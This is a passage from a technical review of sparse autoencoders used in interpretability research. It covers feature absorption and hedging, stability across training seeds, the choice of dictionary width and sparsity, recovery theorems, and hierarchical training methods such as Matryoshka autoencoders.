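| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.7 |
| Fixed groups with separate sparsity weights | 974 | 2,641 | 2.7 |
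| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.7 |
| Hierarchy built into the architecture | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.0 |
| Latents chosen one at a time | 0 | 0 | – |

In the ordinary TopK autoencoder, child features were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled each other. But parent and child activations were largely inconsistent in strength, and an active parent seldom had an active child. In the autoencoder with a built-in hierarchy, parents and children fired together by design, but the children often had no recognisable meaning.

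The Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested parts of the dictionary or nested sparsity levels together, had more consistent activations. The version with nested sparsity levels had the largest and deepest graph among those the training method did not fix in advance. However, around 1,700 of its latents fired on mostly the same images as their closest sibling, so part of that hierarchy may be near-duplicates.

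### Soft absorption

Soft absorption, in which a strong child weakens its parent's activation without reducing it to zero, was common. The conditional correlation was positive on average for every type of autoencoder, but negative for a substantial number of parents in each type. The main trends were the same for all three image encoders, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the problem to how autoencoders are trained.

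The evaluation provides little information about hard absorption because its metrics cover only pairs without severe hard absorption. A city latent that does not activate on any capital fails the 90% requirement, so the pair is left out of the graph.

Scores for soft absorption are also hard to interpret, because the true strengths are unknown. In the identity for nested concepts, the parent's latent has activation s_p + λs_c. If the two strengths vary independently and equally widely, and the activation stays positive, its ordinary correlation with s_c is

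λ/√(1 + λ²).

When λ = −0.5, the dictionary has soft absorption and the correlation is −0.45. The dictionary with λ = 0.5 is just as wrong, but its correlation is +0.45. The true dictionary has a correlation of zero, so the metric would rank it below the λ = 0.5 dictionary, whose capital direction points partly away from "city". If the true strengths instead have a correlation of 0.5, the dictionary with λ = −0.5 has a correlation of zero, and the metric would not detect its soft absorption.

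Activation dominance has a similar weakness, since a child whose source is stronger than its parent's lowers the score even without absorption. Grandien and colleagues checked two of the metrics against ImageNet, a labelled image collection with a known class hierarchy. Abstractness was correct for 94% of the links, and siblings were similar to each other. The check supports the metrics for meaning but cannot validate those for activation strength, because class labels are only present or absent.

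### Retraining with other seeds

Another test is to train the autoencoder again from a different random starting point, or seed, and match the latents of the two runs. It requires no labels and no graph. Researchers have reported quite different levels of agreement for TopK autoencoders:

- *Direction.* Song and colleagues matched latents one to one on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between their decoder directions. They had selected the training settings that gave the highest agreement.
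- *Direction and activity.* Nelson and colleagues found a similarity of 0.81 on the same model. But the overlap between the latents active on a given input was only 0.40, which means that about 23 of the 40 active latents in one run had an active counterpart in the other.
- *Recurrence over many runs.* Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted two latents as the same if their similarity was at least 0.7. A latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.
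- *Recurrence at different sparsity levels.* Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same threshold with three seeds on Pythia-70m. The share of latents that recurred in both other runs was 64% for k = 64, 56% for k = 128 and 3% for k = 256.

Stability also depends on training length. With k = 64, Lim and colleagues found that 15% of the latents they could classify as stable or unstable were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. All their runs used the same data order, which probably made latents easier to match. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30%, from the first section, comes from a much larger dictionary on a larger model.

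### How an absorbed dictionary can pass

A sparsity penalty can lead every run to the same absorbed dictionary, so high agreement between runs shows only that training has a stable solution. The usual thresholds are also too loose to detect absorption when it occurs in only one of two runs. Suppose the source directions for "city" and "capital" are perpendicular, with strengths of 1 and the frequencies used throughout, and one run learns the true dictionary while the other learns the fully absorbed one.

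| Comparison between the two runs | City latents | Capital latents |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of decoder directions | 1 | 0.71 |
| Similarity of encoder vectors | 0.71 | 1 |
| Correlation of activations | 0.89 | 1 |

Every similarity exceeds 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter rule than most, requiring both the encoder and the decoder to match, but these latents would pass that too. They would also pass Lim and colleagues' activation check, which requires a correlation of at least 0.5. The median correlation among their matched latents was 0.90, about the same as for the two city latents here. Looking at the inputs where only one of the matched latents fires would reveal the problem, because those inputs all mention capitals.

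The theory behind seed agreement has a related gap, because its guarantee that two runs will agree can cover an absorbed dictionary but not the correct one. Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders with small reconstruction errors have nearly the same dictionary if their decoder directions are sufficiently distinct and their active latents vary enough. The second condition requires that, for every latent, some pairs of inputs share that latent and no other. The true dictionary for nested concepts violates this condition, because any two inputs that share a capital also share "city". The absorbed dictionary can satisfy it, because its capital latent fires without the city latent.

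Runs may also agree because they started from similar initial values. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that archetypal autoencoders appeared stable because all runs were given the same initial values.

Low agreement between runs doesn't prove that a dictionary is wrong, either. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, the autoencoder had 160 latents for 80 sources. The learned directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but only 0.77 to those of other runs. With spare latents, several can match the same source, and the extra latents differ between runs.

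### Whether dependent concepts are less stable

If nesting leaves a child concept's direction undetermined and training settles on one at random, the latents for child concepts should differ more between runs than other latents do. They should agree between runs if the sparsity penalty determines the direction. The evidence is indirect because these seed studies used language models in which the dependent concepts were unknown.

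Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours were more stable. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more room for alternatives. The average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours predicted stability better than any other single property they tried, including how often the latent fires. They suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run must represent.

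Absorption could also explain this result. If the latents for "Paris", "Rome" and "Cairo" had each absorbed a city direction as strong as their own, their decoder directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to one another, even if the underlying sources were perpendicular. Absorption would crowd the latents in this way, and they would be stable across runs because every run uses the same penalty.

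Gerasimov and colleagues provide some evidence for the other possibility. The unstable latents they found occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and that part was similar in every run. In an artificial test, autoencoders recovered the subspace of a group of sources but not the individual directions. This resembles the ambiguity within an independent subspace. But the unstable latents in GPT-2 spanned roughly 60% of the available dimensions, far more than the plane spanned by one parent and child, so the result doesn't show that nested concepts cause the instability.

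Frequency complicates any comparison because rarer latents tend to be less stable between runs. Song and colleagues found an average similarity between runs of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. A child is always at least as rare as its parent, so it would tend to be less stable even if nesting had no effect. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents were also rarer, firing on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones. Many spelling concepts are nested, but their rarity could explain this difference instead.

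Repeating the first-letter test across seeds and comparing words of similar frequency could distinguish these explanations. The S latent should fail to activate on largely the same words in every run if the penalty controls absorption, but on different words from run to run if the choice is arbitrary.

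## Choosing dictionary size and sparsity for correlated concepts

A dictionary's width and L0 both affect which directions it learns when concepts are correlated, and retraining with another seed changes neither. A dictionary with too few latents, or too few active ones, mixes concepts together. Researchers disagree about whether very large dictionaries separate them.

### One latent for two concepts

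If a dictionary has a single latent and the activations contain "city" and "capital", the direction with the least squared error is about a_city + 0.24a_capital, as calculated earlier. Tilting the latent slightly from a_city to a_city + εa_capital raises the squared error on "Lyon" from 0 to about ε², but lowers it on "Paris" from 1 to about 1 − 2ε. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the total. With the frequencies used throughout, the best tilt lowers the average error by 24%.

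Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They trained autoencoders with one latent on two perpendicular sources, each with strength 1. The latent tracked the more common source.

A simple formula accounts for their results. Assume that the latent has activation 1 whenever the tracked source is active, and 0 otherwise. When the latent is off, only the decoder's bias can reconstruct the missing source, and its best value is the share of those inputs on which the missing source is active. When the latent is on, the bias and the latent together should match the corresponding share for those inputs. The latent has to supply the difference:

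h = P(missing source, given the tracked one) − P(missing source, without the tracked one)

Its decoder direction becomes a_tracked + h·a_missing. The table compares h with what the trained autoencoders learned.

| Relation between the sources | Missing source active, given the tracked one | Missing source active, without the tracked one | h | Missing direction in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
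| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | None, but the bias contained 0.2 of it |
| Nested | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | About a quarter as much as the tracked direction |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | A positive part with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | A negative part |

In the nested case, the trained latent gives the child's direction a weight slightly above h. The latent activates more strongly when the child is present, so a larger tilt toward the child is worthwhile. If the child accompanies its parent on three quarters of the parent's inputs, the best direction is about a_parent + 0.85a_child, a nearly even mixture.

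A stronger L1 penalty prevents hedging only when concepts are positively correlated but not nested. In that case, the tilted latent also fires when the missing source occurs alone, and the penalty discourages these extra activations. Nesting and negative correlation produce no extra activations to penalize, because a nested child never occurs without its parent and a negative component does not make the latent fire more often.

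Varied supports do not prevent hedging either. For "rain" and "umbrella", h is 0.198, almost the same as the 0.2 for "city" and "capital", although the data identify the umbrella direction but not the capital direction. Mutual exclusion has a weaker effect when concepts are rare. If dogs and birds each appear on 5% of inputs, and never together, a dog latent includes the bird direction with a coefficient of only about −0.05.

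### How hedging differs from absorption

Adding a second latent to the toy model removed hedging, and the autoencoder learned both directions correctly whether the correlation was positive or negative. When the sources are nested, however, the second latent makes absorption possible.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Squared error, when a concept has no latent | A penalty or limit on active latents |
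| Dependence required | Any correlation | Nesting, or something close to it |
| Direction that goes wrong for a nested pair | The parent's | The child's |
| Encoder and decoder | Both contain the same mixture | They differ |
| Effect of a wider dictionary, according to Chanin and colleagues | Less hedging | More absorption |

According to the last row, narrowing a dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging, and widening it does the reverse. The research on large dictionaries below conflicts with the claim that widening increases absorption.

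### Hedging in language models

The true sources in a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by adding latents. They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. A copy without the new latents received the same extra training. If an old latent had been hedging, adding a latent for the missing concept should remove that concept's direction from the old one. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved within the space spanned by the new ones, compared with the copy, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. They used decoder directions because absorption changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

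In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with dictionary widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was much stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but it did not reach zero at any width. L0 had much less effect, although BatchTopK autoencoders hedged somewhat more when L0 was very low.

The measure itself may cause part of the decline with width. Adding 64 latents enlarges the narrowest dictionary by half but the widest by only a thousandth. There, most old latents probably have no connection to any new concept, which lowers the average. The measure is therefore better evidence that hedging occurs than of how quickly it declines with width.

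In one example, a single latent added to a dictionary of width 8,192 came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this new direction responded to "rel", an attribute web pages use for links to style sheets and other files. The old latent looks like a parent that had included part of a missing child.

### Too few active latents

Even a dictionary with enough latents for every concept can mix concepts if too few latents may be active at once. Suppose a dictionary has two latents for "rain" and "umbrella", but only one may fire on each text. With the true directions, every text that mentions both concepts has a squared error of 1. Replacing the umbrella direction with an even mixture of rain and umbrella removes that error, but adds an error of 0.5 on the rare texts that mention only an umbrella. If texts with both concepts are about 100 times as common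 as texts with only an umbrella, the average error becomes about 200 times smaller. If two latents may fire, the true dictionary has no error and the mixture loses its advantage.

*Sparse but Wrong* (David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2025) examines how an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect latents. According to Peng and colleagues, the paper found that the wrong L0 makes learned directions correlated with one another, and suggested choosing L0 by how close to perpendicular they are. In the example above, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71 when one latent may fire and 0 when two may. The method depends on the source directions being nearly perpendicular. If a network gives related concepts similar directions, the method would favour an L0 that makes those directions look more distinct than they are.

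Setting L0 too high causes other errors. In *SynthSAEBench*, the artificial test set from the first section, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 16,384 sources in 768 dimensions, about two thirds of them in trees of nested concepts. They trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, latents fired on more of the inputs that contained their source, but also on more inputs that lacked it.

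No setting avoided both errors. The latents' best average F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common sources. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect the sources much more accurately than the latents did.

The best L0 also depends on width. An average input had 34 active sources, but a dictionary of 4,096 latents can represent at most a quarter of all sources, so some active sources have no latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an L0 of 25 in their further tests because it suited most of the autoencoders. A wider dictionary would need a higher L0, so increasing only the width could make a suitable L0 too low.

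Reconstruction error is a poor guide for choosing dictionary size or sparsity. Stronger correlations between sources improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging. The autoencoder that chose its latents one at a time reconstructed the activations best, but its latents matched the sources poorly. More variation in the sources' strengths brought decoder directions closer to the true ones but lowered F1, because weak sources became harder to distinguish from interference.

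### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about dictionaries that are too small. They prove that such a dictionary still recovers the most common sources, and that a larger one recovers more. They call this the recovery principle.

The theorem concerns a dictionary with m latents, fewer than the number of sources. It makes the following assumptions:

- Exactly K sources are active on every input, and the dictionary may use up to K latents.
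- Whenever one source is active, every other source is absent with at least some fixed probability.
- The strengths of the active sources vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, with a density that is neither too high nor too low anywhere.
- The dictionary satisfies the inequality with the constant γ from the section on identification theorems, which prevents any small set of its directions from being nearly dependent.
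- Its squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which source i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all sources except the m most common. For any desired accuracy there is a constant C such that the dictionary recovers every source with

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m).

Recovery means that one latent has nearly the right direction and also fires on nearly the right inputs.

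The proof compares the learned dictionary with one that contains the m most common true directions. The second dictionary's error is at most K·T(m), so the learned dictionary's error must also be small. If a source is common enough, the learned dictionary must therefore accurately reconstruct most inputs that contain it. The proof then matches subspaces and intersects them, as in Hillar and Sommer's argument, but allows for small errors.

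The theorem is compatible with hedging. The probability of a missing source, given a tracked one, is at most the ratio of their frequencies, so the weights of the missing directions that hedging adds to source i's latent sum to at most T(m)/pᵢ. This bound is small exactly when the theorem's condition holds. Hedging does the most damage when the missing concepts are nearly as common as the tracked one.

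The guarantee is quantitatively weak. If frequencies fall in proportion to rank^(−α) with α > 1, the number of sources it covers grows as m^(1−1/α). For α = 2, quadrupling the dictionary's width only doubles that number. With K = 32 and γ = 0.5, the steps of the proof also give a constant C above 10³⁰⁰⁰, so no realistic dictionary satisfies the condition. The theorem shows that recovery eventually happens as the dictionary widens, but it does not establish the width at which this occurs.

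Peng and colleagues say that the bound is not tight, and their simulations recover far more than it guarantees. The simulations used eight active sources per input, with independent strengths between 0 and 1. When the dictionaries also had eight active latents and the frequency exponent was 1.6, at least 92% of the latents at each width had a counterpart with a similar firing pattern in every wider dictionary. With far too few active latents, many decoder directions still had counterparts but their firing patterns often did not, so an analyst who compares only directions could miss the problem.

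### Nested concepts in the theory

Nesting violates the assumption that each source is sometimes absent when another is present, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for it. They consider families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough compared with the families that don't fit into the dictionary, three different latents recover the firing patterns of the parent and both children.

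This theorem guarantees, for example, a latent that fires on all dogs and another that fires on huskies. It does not guarantee their directions, because one can still add a multiple of the parent's direction (dog) to each child's (husky). The husky latent's direction may therefore not be safe to use for editing activations.

The theorem's assumption about strengths rules out absorption. The theorem does not apply when all strengths are 1, as in the toy experiments on absorption.

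### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which each turn a text into a single vector. They trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million vectors, with widths doubling from 512 to 131,072. They raised the number of active latents from 32 in the four narrowest dictionaries to 128 in the two widest.

If larger dictionaries keep the common sources, many latents in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. The table shows the share that did, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. The last column gives the share that matched when the same Gemini dictionary was retrained with a different seed.

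| Width | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, 128 active latents | Nemotron, 128 active latents | Gemini, different seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 43% | 41% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 59% | 64% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% | 54% |

Peng and colleagues emphasise a figure of roughly 70%, which is for width 4,096. The share is lower at width 32,768, but at that width even two runs with the same settings agree on only 54% of latents, so differences between seeds could explain much of the drop. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

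The threshold is too loose to show that each persistent latent represents a single concept. The "ab" latent at width 2,048, described earlier, also contains part of the "a" direction. If the "a" and "ab" directions in the largest dictionary are nearly perpendicular, this latent still has a similarity of about 0.85 to the "ab" direction and would count as a match.

The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different datasets will share the concepts common in both. Across five training sets, pairs of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, whereas directions from principal component analysis usually overlapped by about 1% and never by more than 15%. The dictionaries therefore depend less on the dataset than principal components do, although shared absorption could also contribute to the overlap.

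The most direct test, by Peng and colleagues, used labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. For each concept, they chose the latent and threshold with the best F1 on one part of the data and measured F1 on the rest. Average F1 was highest at a dictionary width of 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of all three hierarchies, including the broadest. To detect places, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is [city] in", because no dictionary reliably recovered continents from city names alone.

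For some letters, a single latent covered the parent concept in small and large dictionaries but not at a width in between. At width 512, a latent for words that start with "a" fired on at least 88% of the test words for each of four two-letter prefixes. At width 2,048, the best such latent fired on all words that start with "ah" but on only 24% of those that start with "ab". At width 131,072, the best one fired on at least 93% of the words for each prefix.

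The dip vanished when the smaller dictionaries also had 128 active latents. Peng and colleagues conclude that too low an L0 may be the main cause of splitting. Their widest dictionaries had four times as many active latents as their narrowest, so the trend with width can't be attributed to width alone.

### Atoms and molecules

Peng and colleagues explain the dip by comparing sources to atoms and learned mixtures to molecules. Take a family of a "pet" parent with "cat" and "dog" children, where all three source directions are perpendicular. What the dictionary learns depends on how many latents it devotes to the family:

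- *One latent.* It points along 2a_pet + a_cat + a_dog and fires on every pet. This is hedging.
- *Two latents.* They point along a_pet + a_cat and a_pet + a_dog, and no latent fires on both cats and dogs.
- *Three latents.* The dictionary can have a separate latent for each concept, so a latent for all pets returns.

The last step requires strengths that vary. If every strength is 1, two latents already reconstruct every input exactly with only one active at a time, so a third brings no benefit. But if the parent's and child's strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a single "pet plus cat" latent leaves an eighth of the average squared length unexplained. A separate pet latent removes this error for both cats and dogs, as long as L0 is high enough for two latents to be active.

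A latent can also mix concepts that are not nested. In the Gemini dictionary of width 4,096, one latent responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues approximated its direction with 17 directions from the largest dictionary, several of which respond to only one of these meanings.

The similarity between related directions provides further evidence. Among the latents for "a" and its two-letter prefixes, the median cosine similarity was 0.144 at width 32,768 and 0.008 at width 131,072. If the children's directions would be perpendicular without a shared component of "a", each contains about 0.41 times as much of "a" as of its own direction at the smaller width, and about 0.09 times as much at the larger. On that assumption, most of the shared component had disappeared at the larger width. However, L0, the number of active latents,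 also doubled between these widths, so the comparison does not separate its effect from that of width.

Peng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the large autoencoders that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. In those autoencoders, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is close to latents for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. They predict that the directions of these latents are similar because each includes a shared San Francisco component, and that the sparsity penalty was too strong.

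### An L1 penalty with unlimited width

Dorrell reaches the opposite conclusion for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. If two latents with different directions are active on an input, a single latent pointing directly at that input could reconstruct it equally well with less total activation, because the sum of two vectors in different directions is shorter than their two lengths added together. If latents are unlimited, replacing the pair with that single latent lowers the loss, so one latent per data point can achieve the lowest possible loss.

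The dictionary needs fewer latents if several data points lie on the same ray from the decoder's bias, since one latent can cover the whole ray. Points very close to the bias need no latent. In one test, Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on cross-shaped data, and it used only four, one for each arm.

If "city" and "capital" both have strength 1, "Lyon" lies on the ray along a_city and "Paris" on the ray along a_city + a_capital. Latents for these two directions, the absorbed pair, are enough at any dictionary width. If the strengths vary independently, almost every mention of a capital lies on its own ray. A wider dictionary can then lower its loss by adding latents for different proportions of "city" and "capital", but these latents do not recover the separate capital direction.

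Practical dictionaries are far from this limit. Peng and colleagues' largest has about one latent for every 700 training vectors. At such widths latents are still scarce, so a composite latent is worthwhile only if its combination is common enough. Dorrell's result describes what the L1 penalty favors in the limit, but not whether absorption increases or decreases as the dictionary widens toward it.

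*A is for Absorption* provides the evidence at practical widths. Absorption rates rose with dictionary width, and none of the tested sizes or sparsities eliminated absorption.

### Where the disagreement lies

The sparsity rule explains much of the theoretical conflict. An L1 penalty favours the absorbed dictionary for "Paris", however many latents are available. With a fixed limit on active latents, using both latents adds no penalty if the limit is high enough. If the limit is too low, absorption frees a latent for something else, as in the BatchTopK experiment described earlier. Peng and colleagues assume that the limit equals the true number of active sources, but no one knows that number for a real network.

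A high limit alone does not rule out Dorrell's solution. With unlimited width, one latent per data point also gives zero error under a fixed L0, so the true dictionary does not score better on the objective. The theorems exclude this solution by requiring that no small set of directions is nearly linearly dependent. Two latents must have a cosine similarity of at most 1 − γ², or 0.75 for γ = 0.5, so nearly identical data points cannot each have their own latent. Three directions in one plane are always dependent, so a permitted dictionary also cannot contain "blue", "square" and their sum.

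Training a TopK autoencoder enforces no such rule. The recovery theorems also cover only dictionaries with fewer latents than sources, so we cannot use them to predict what a trained autoencoder would do with spare latents. It might leave them unused or add composites.

The models differ too. *A is for Absorption* examined activations inside language models and treated individual words as the children of a letter, whereas Peng and colleagues examined vectors for whole texts and used two-letter prefixes as children. Dictionary size alone probably doesn't explain the different results, because the widest dictionaries had 43 latents per dimension for Gemini embeddings and about 28 for Gemma 2 2B.

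The two studies also measured different things. At width 131,072, Peng and colleagues' "a" latent fired on at least 93% of the test words for each of the four prefixes, so at most a few of those words could show hard absorption. But weak firing also counts in this test, so the result can't rule out soft absorption.

### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment would vary width and L0 separately on the same activations. One could train TopK autoencoders on a layer of Gemma 2 2B at widths from 16,000 to at least a million, using 32 to 512 active latents and several seeds at each width. The first-letter test would then measure how much of each letter's direction comes from latents for individual words, including when the letter latent still fires weakly.

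If Peng and colleagues are right, absorption should eventually fall with width once L0 is high enough, and the S latent should fire on words like "short" again. If absorption keeps rising with width at every L0, larger dictionaries do not solve it in language models. A matching set of autoencoders with an L1 penalty would show whether the penalty is responsible. Running the same test on the embedding models would show whether the type of model matters.

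Artificial data could test the assumption about strengths. In *SynthSAEBench*, a child's strength scales with its parent's, so the ratio between them usually stays close to 1, which readily allows absorption. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, the strengths are independent, so some inputs have a strong child and a very weak parent.

One could train dictionaries with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents on both versions, keeping the rest of the benchmark the same. The narrowest would show how much hedging occurs, the middle one has as many latents as sources, and the widest would show whether spare latents stay unused or turn into composites. If the dictionaries recover the parents only when strengths are independent, one could then estimate how often a real network represents a child strongly and its parent weakly.

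## Training methods that build in a hierarchy

The exact dictionaries for "Lyon" and "Paris" all have the same reconstruction error, and an ordinary sparsity penalty selects the absorbed one. Several training methods add an assumption about hierarchy to select a different dictionary. We compare their effects using λ, the multiple of the city direction that a dictionary subtracts from the capital direction. The true dictionary has λ = 0 and the absorbed one has λ = −1. Unless we name a source, the calculations below are our own and use the same frequencies, strengths and perpendicular directions as before.

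### Matryoshka autoencoders

The best-known method is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points. The encoder works as usual, but the latents before each cut-off must reconstruct the input without help from later ones. The loss adds up the errors of all levels:

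L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the last level is the full dictionary.

Suppose the first level contains only a city latent and the second adds a capital latent. In an exact dictionary, the city latent has activation 1 + λ on "Paris", so the first level misses a_capital − λa_city. Its squared error is 1 + λ², which is 1 for the true dictionary (λ = 0) and 2 for the absorbed one (λ = −1). The second level has no error for any λ, so the total error across both levels is lowest at λ = 0.

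This result depends on the source directions being perpendicular. If their cosine similarity is c, the first level's error is lowest at λ = c, where the capital latent is perpendicular to the city latent. Like tied weights, the method selects the perpendicular dictionary whether or not the network's directions are perpendicular.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on Nabeshima's toy model, a tree of sources in 20 dimensions where a child can occur only with its parent. An ordinary autoencoder showed the usual absorption. In the Matryoshka version, the parents' latents fired correctly, and the decoder directions matched the sources apart from small errors.

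A small language model trained on children's stories showed the same pattern. An ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent often did not activate on those names because they had latents of their own. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had both the general latent and the specific ones.

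The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and five levels, the smallest of which had 2,048. At an L0 of 40, the results on the first-letter test were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, because absorption saves active latents that an ordinary dictionary can use elsewhere. Training also took about 50% longer. The Matryoshka latents shared fewer components. In a separate comparison with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK.

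The evidence from probing is mixed. When Bussmann and colleagues used the best single latent to classify texts in 35 tasks, such as identifying a profession or a language, Matryoshka latents beat BatchTopK latents at every sparsity level. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) did not find this advantage when it compared seven methods at a width of 12,288 and an L0 of about 128. The table shows four of them. The image models (CLIP and DINOv2) and the language models (Pythia and GPT-2) are scored on different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column.

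| Best single latent | CLIP | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sparse coding | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Matryoshka autoencoders also had no clear advantage on networks trained to play chess and Othello, where the state of the board provides known concepts. Bussmann and colleagues report scores similar to those of other methods at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0.

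### Hedging in the inner levels

Each inner level has too few latents, so it tends to hedge, as in the earlier one-latent direction a_city + 0.24a_capital. Adding the full dictionary as a second level with equal weight halves the tilt toward a_capital to 0.12, because a tilted city latent makes the full dictionary reconstruct "Lyon" less accurately. The capital latent then points along a_capital − 0.12a_city. Both directions are slightly wrong, but they give a total loss 12% lower than the true dictionary does.

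If a parent has several children, the parent's latent includes a little of each child. On an input with one child, that child's latent must cancel its siblings' parts, so the children's directions point slightly away from one another.

One remedy is to give the inner levels less weight, but this also weakens their protection against absorption. Suppose the inner level has weight w, the full dictionary has weight 1, and training adds the L1 penalty from earlier sections with β = 0.01. Treating the two effects separately gives approximately:

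| Inner weight w | Capital direction in the city latent, from hedging | City direction in the capital latent, from absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.53 |

Bussmann and colleagues tested a version of this remedy, weighting each level by the number of latents it adds. They found that the reconstructions disturbed the language model's predictions less than with equal weights, but absorption was worse. They did not measure hedging directly.

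They also tried blocking the larger levels from influencing the latents of the smaller ones. In the example above, this would restore the full tilt of 0.24. The change reduced absorption at low L0 but worsened probing and the removal of unwanted concepts, as one might expect if hedging had increased.

The loss gives the early positions to whatever reduces the squared error most, which may not be the general concepts that the method assumes come first. If the capital source were ten times as strong as the city source, the first latent would point roughly along a_capital + 0.1a_city. It would reconstruct "Paris" by itself, and the later city latent would add nothing by firing there, so absorption would return. The levels also don't prevent absorption when a parent and its child fall between the same two cut-offs, because every level then contains both latents or neither.

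### The geometry of categories

Other methods build parent and child latents into the autoencoder itself. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on work by Kiho Park and colleagues on how language models represent categories. According to that work, a category such as "dog" has both a direction that indicates whether the concept is present and a low-dimensional subspace in which the breeds form the corners of a polytope (a shape with flat sides, such as a triangle or a pyramid). The vector for "corgi" is the sum of the "dog" vector and a vector, perpendicular to it, for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

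Assuming perpendicular directions would determine λ, but whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the coordinates. Stretching the activation space along one axis changes the angles between directions, while every concept stays active on the same inputs and every exact dictionary stays exact. Assuming perpendicularity therefore also requires an assumption about which coordinates are relevant to the network.

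### Parent latents with their own children

The autoencoder of Muchane and colleagues processes an activation in four steps:

1. A top-level autoencoder selects the 32 most active parent latents.
2. Each selected parent projects the activation into its own subspace of four or eight dimensions.
3. A small autoencoder in that subspace activates one of the parent's 16 or 64 children.
4. The reconstruction adds up the contributions of all the selected parents and children.

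A child can therefore fire only when its parent does. This rules out the fully absorbed dictionary, in which the city latent is off on "Paris", but it allows λ = −0.9, where the city latent fires weakly. Another loss term discourages partial absorption by penalizing the error when the parents alone reconstruct the input. This term has a weight of 0.1, so it works like a Matryoshka level with w = 0.1.

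Muchane and colleagues trained their model on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. Their model reconstructed activations better than ordinary TopK autoencoders. Part of this gain may come from the children, since up to 32 of them can be active in addition to the 32 parents. On the first-letter test, absorption was lower than in the ordinary autoencoders and grew more slowly with width.

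The latents also depended less on language. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. The English and French sets differed by an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary autoencoder.

The design assumes that siblings are mutually exclusive. Lisbon is both a capital and a port, but a city latent can activate only one child at a time, so the dictionary would need a composite latent for "capital and port" or leave part of the activation out. A child with several parents needs a separate copy under each. If "umbrella" becomes a child of "rain", it cannot fire on text about umbrellas in the sun unless the rain latent fires there by mistake.

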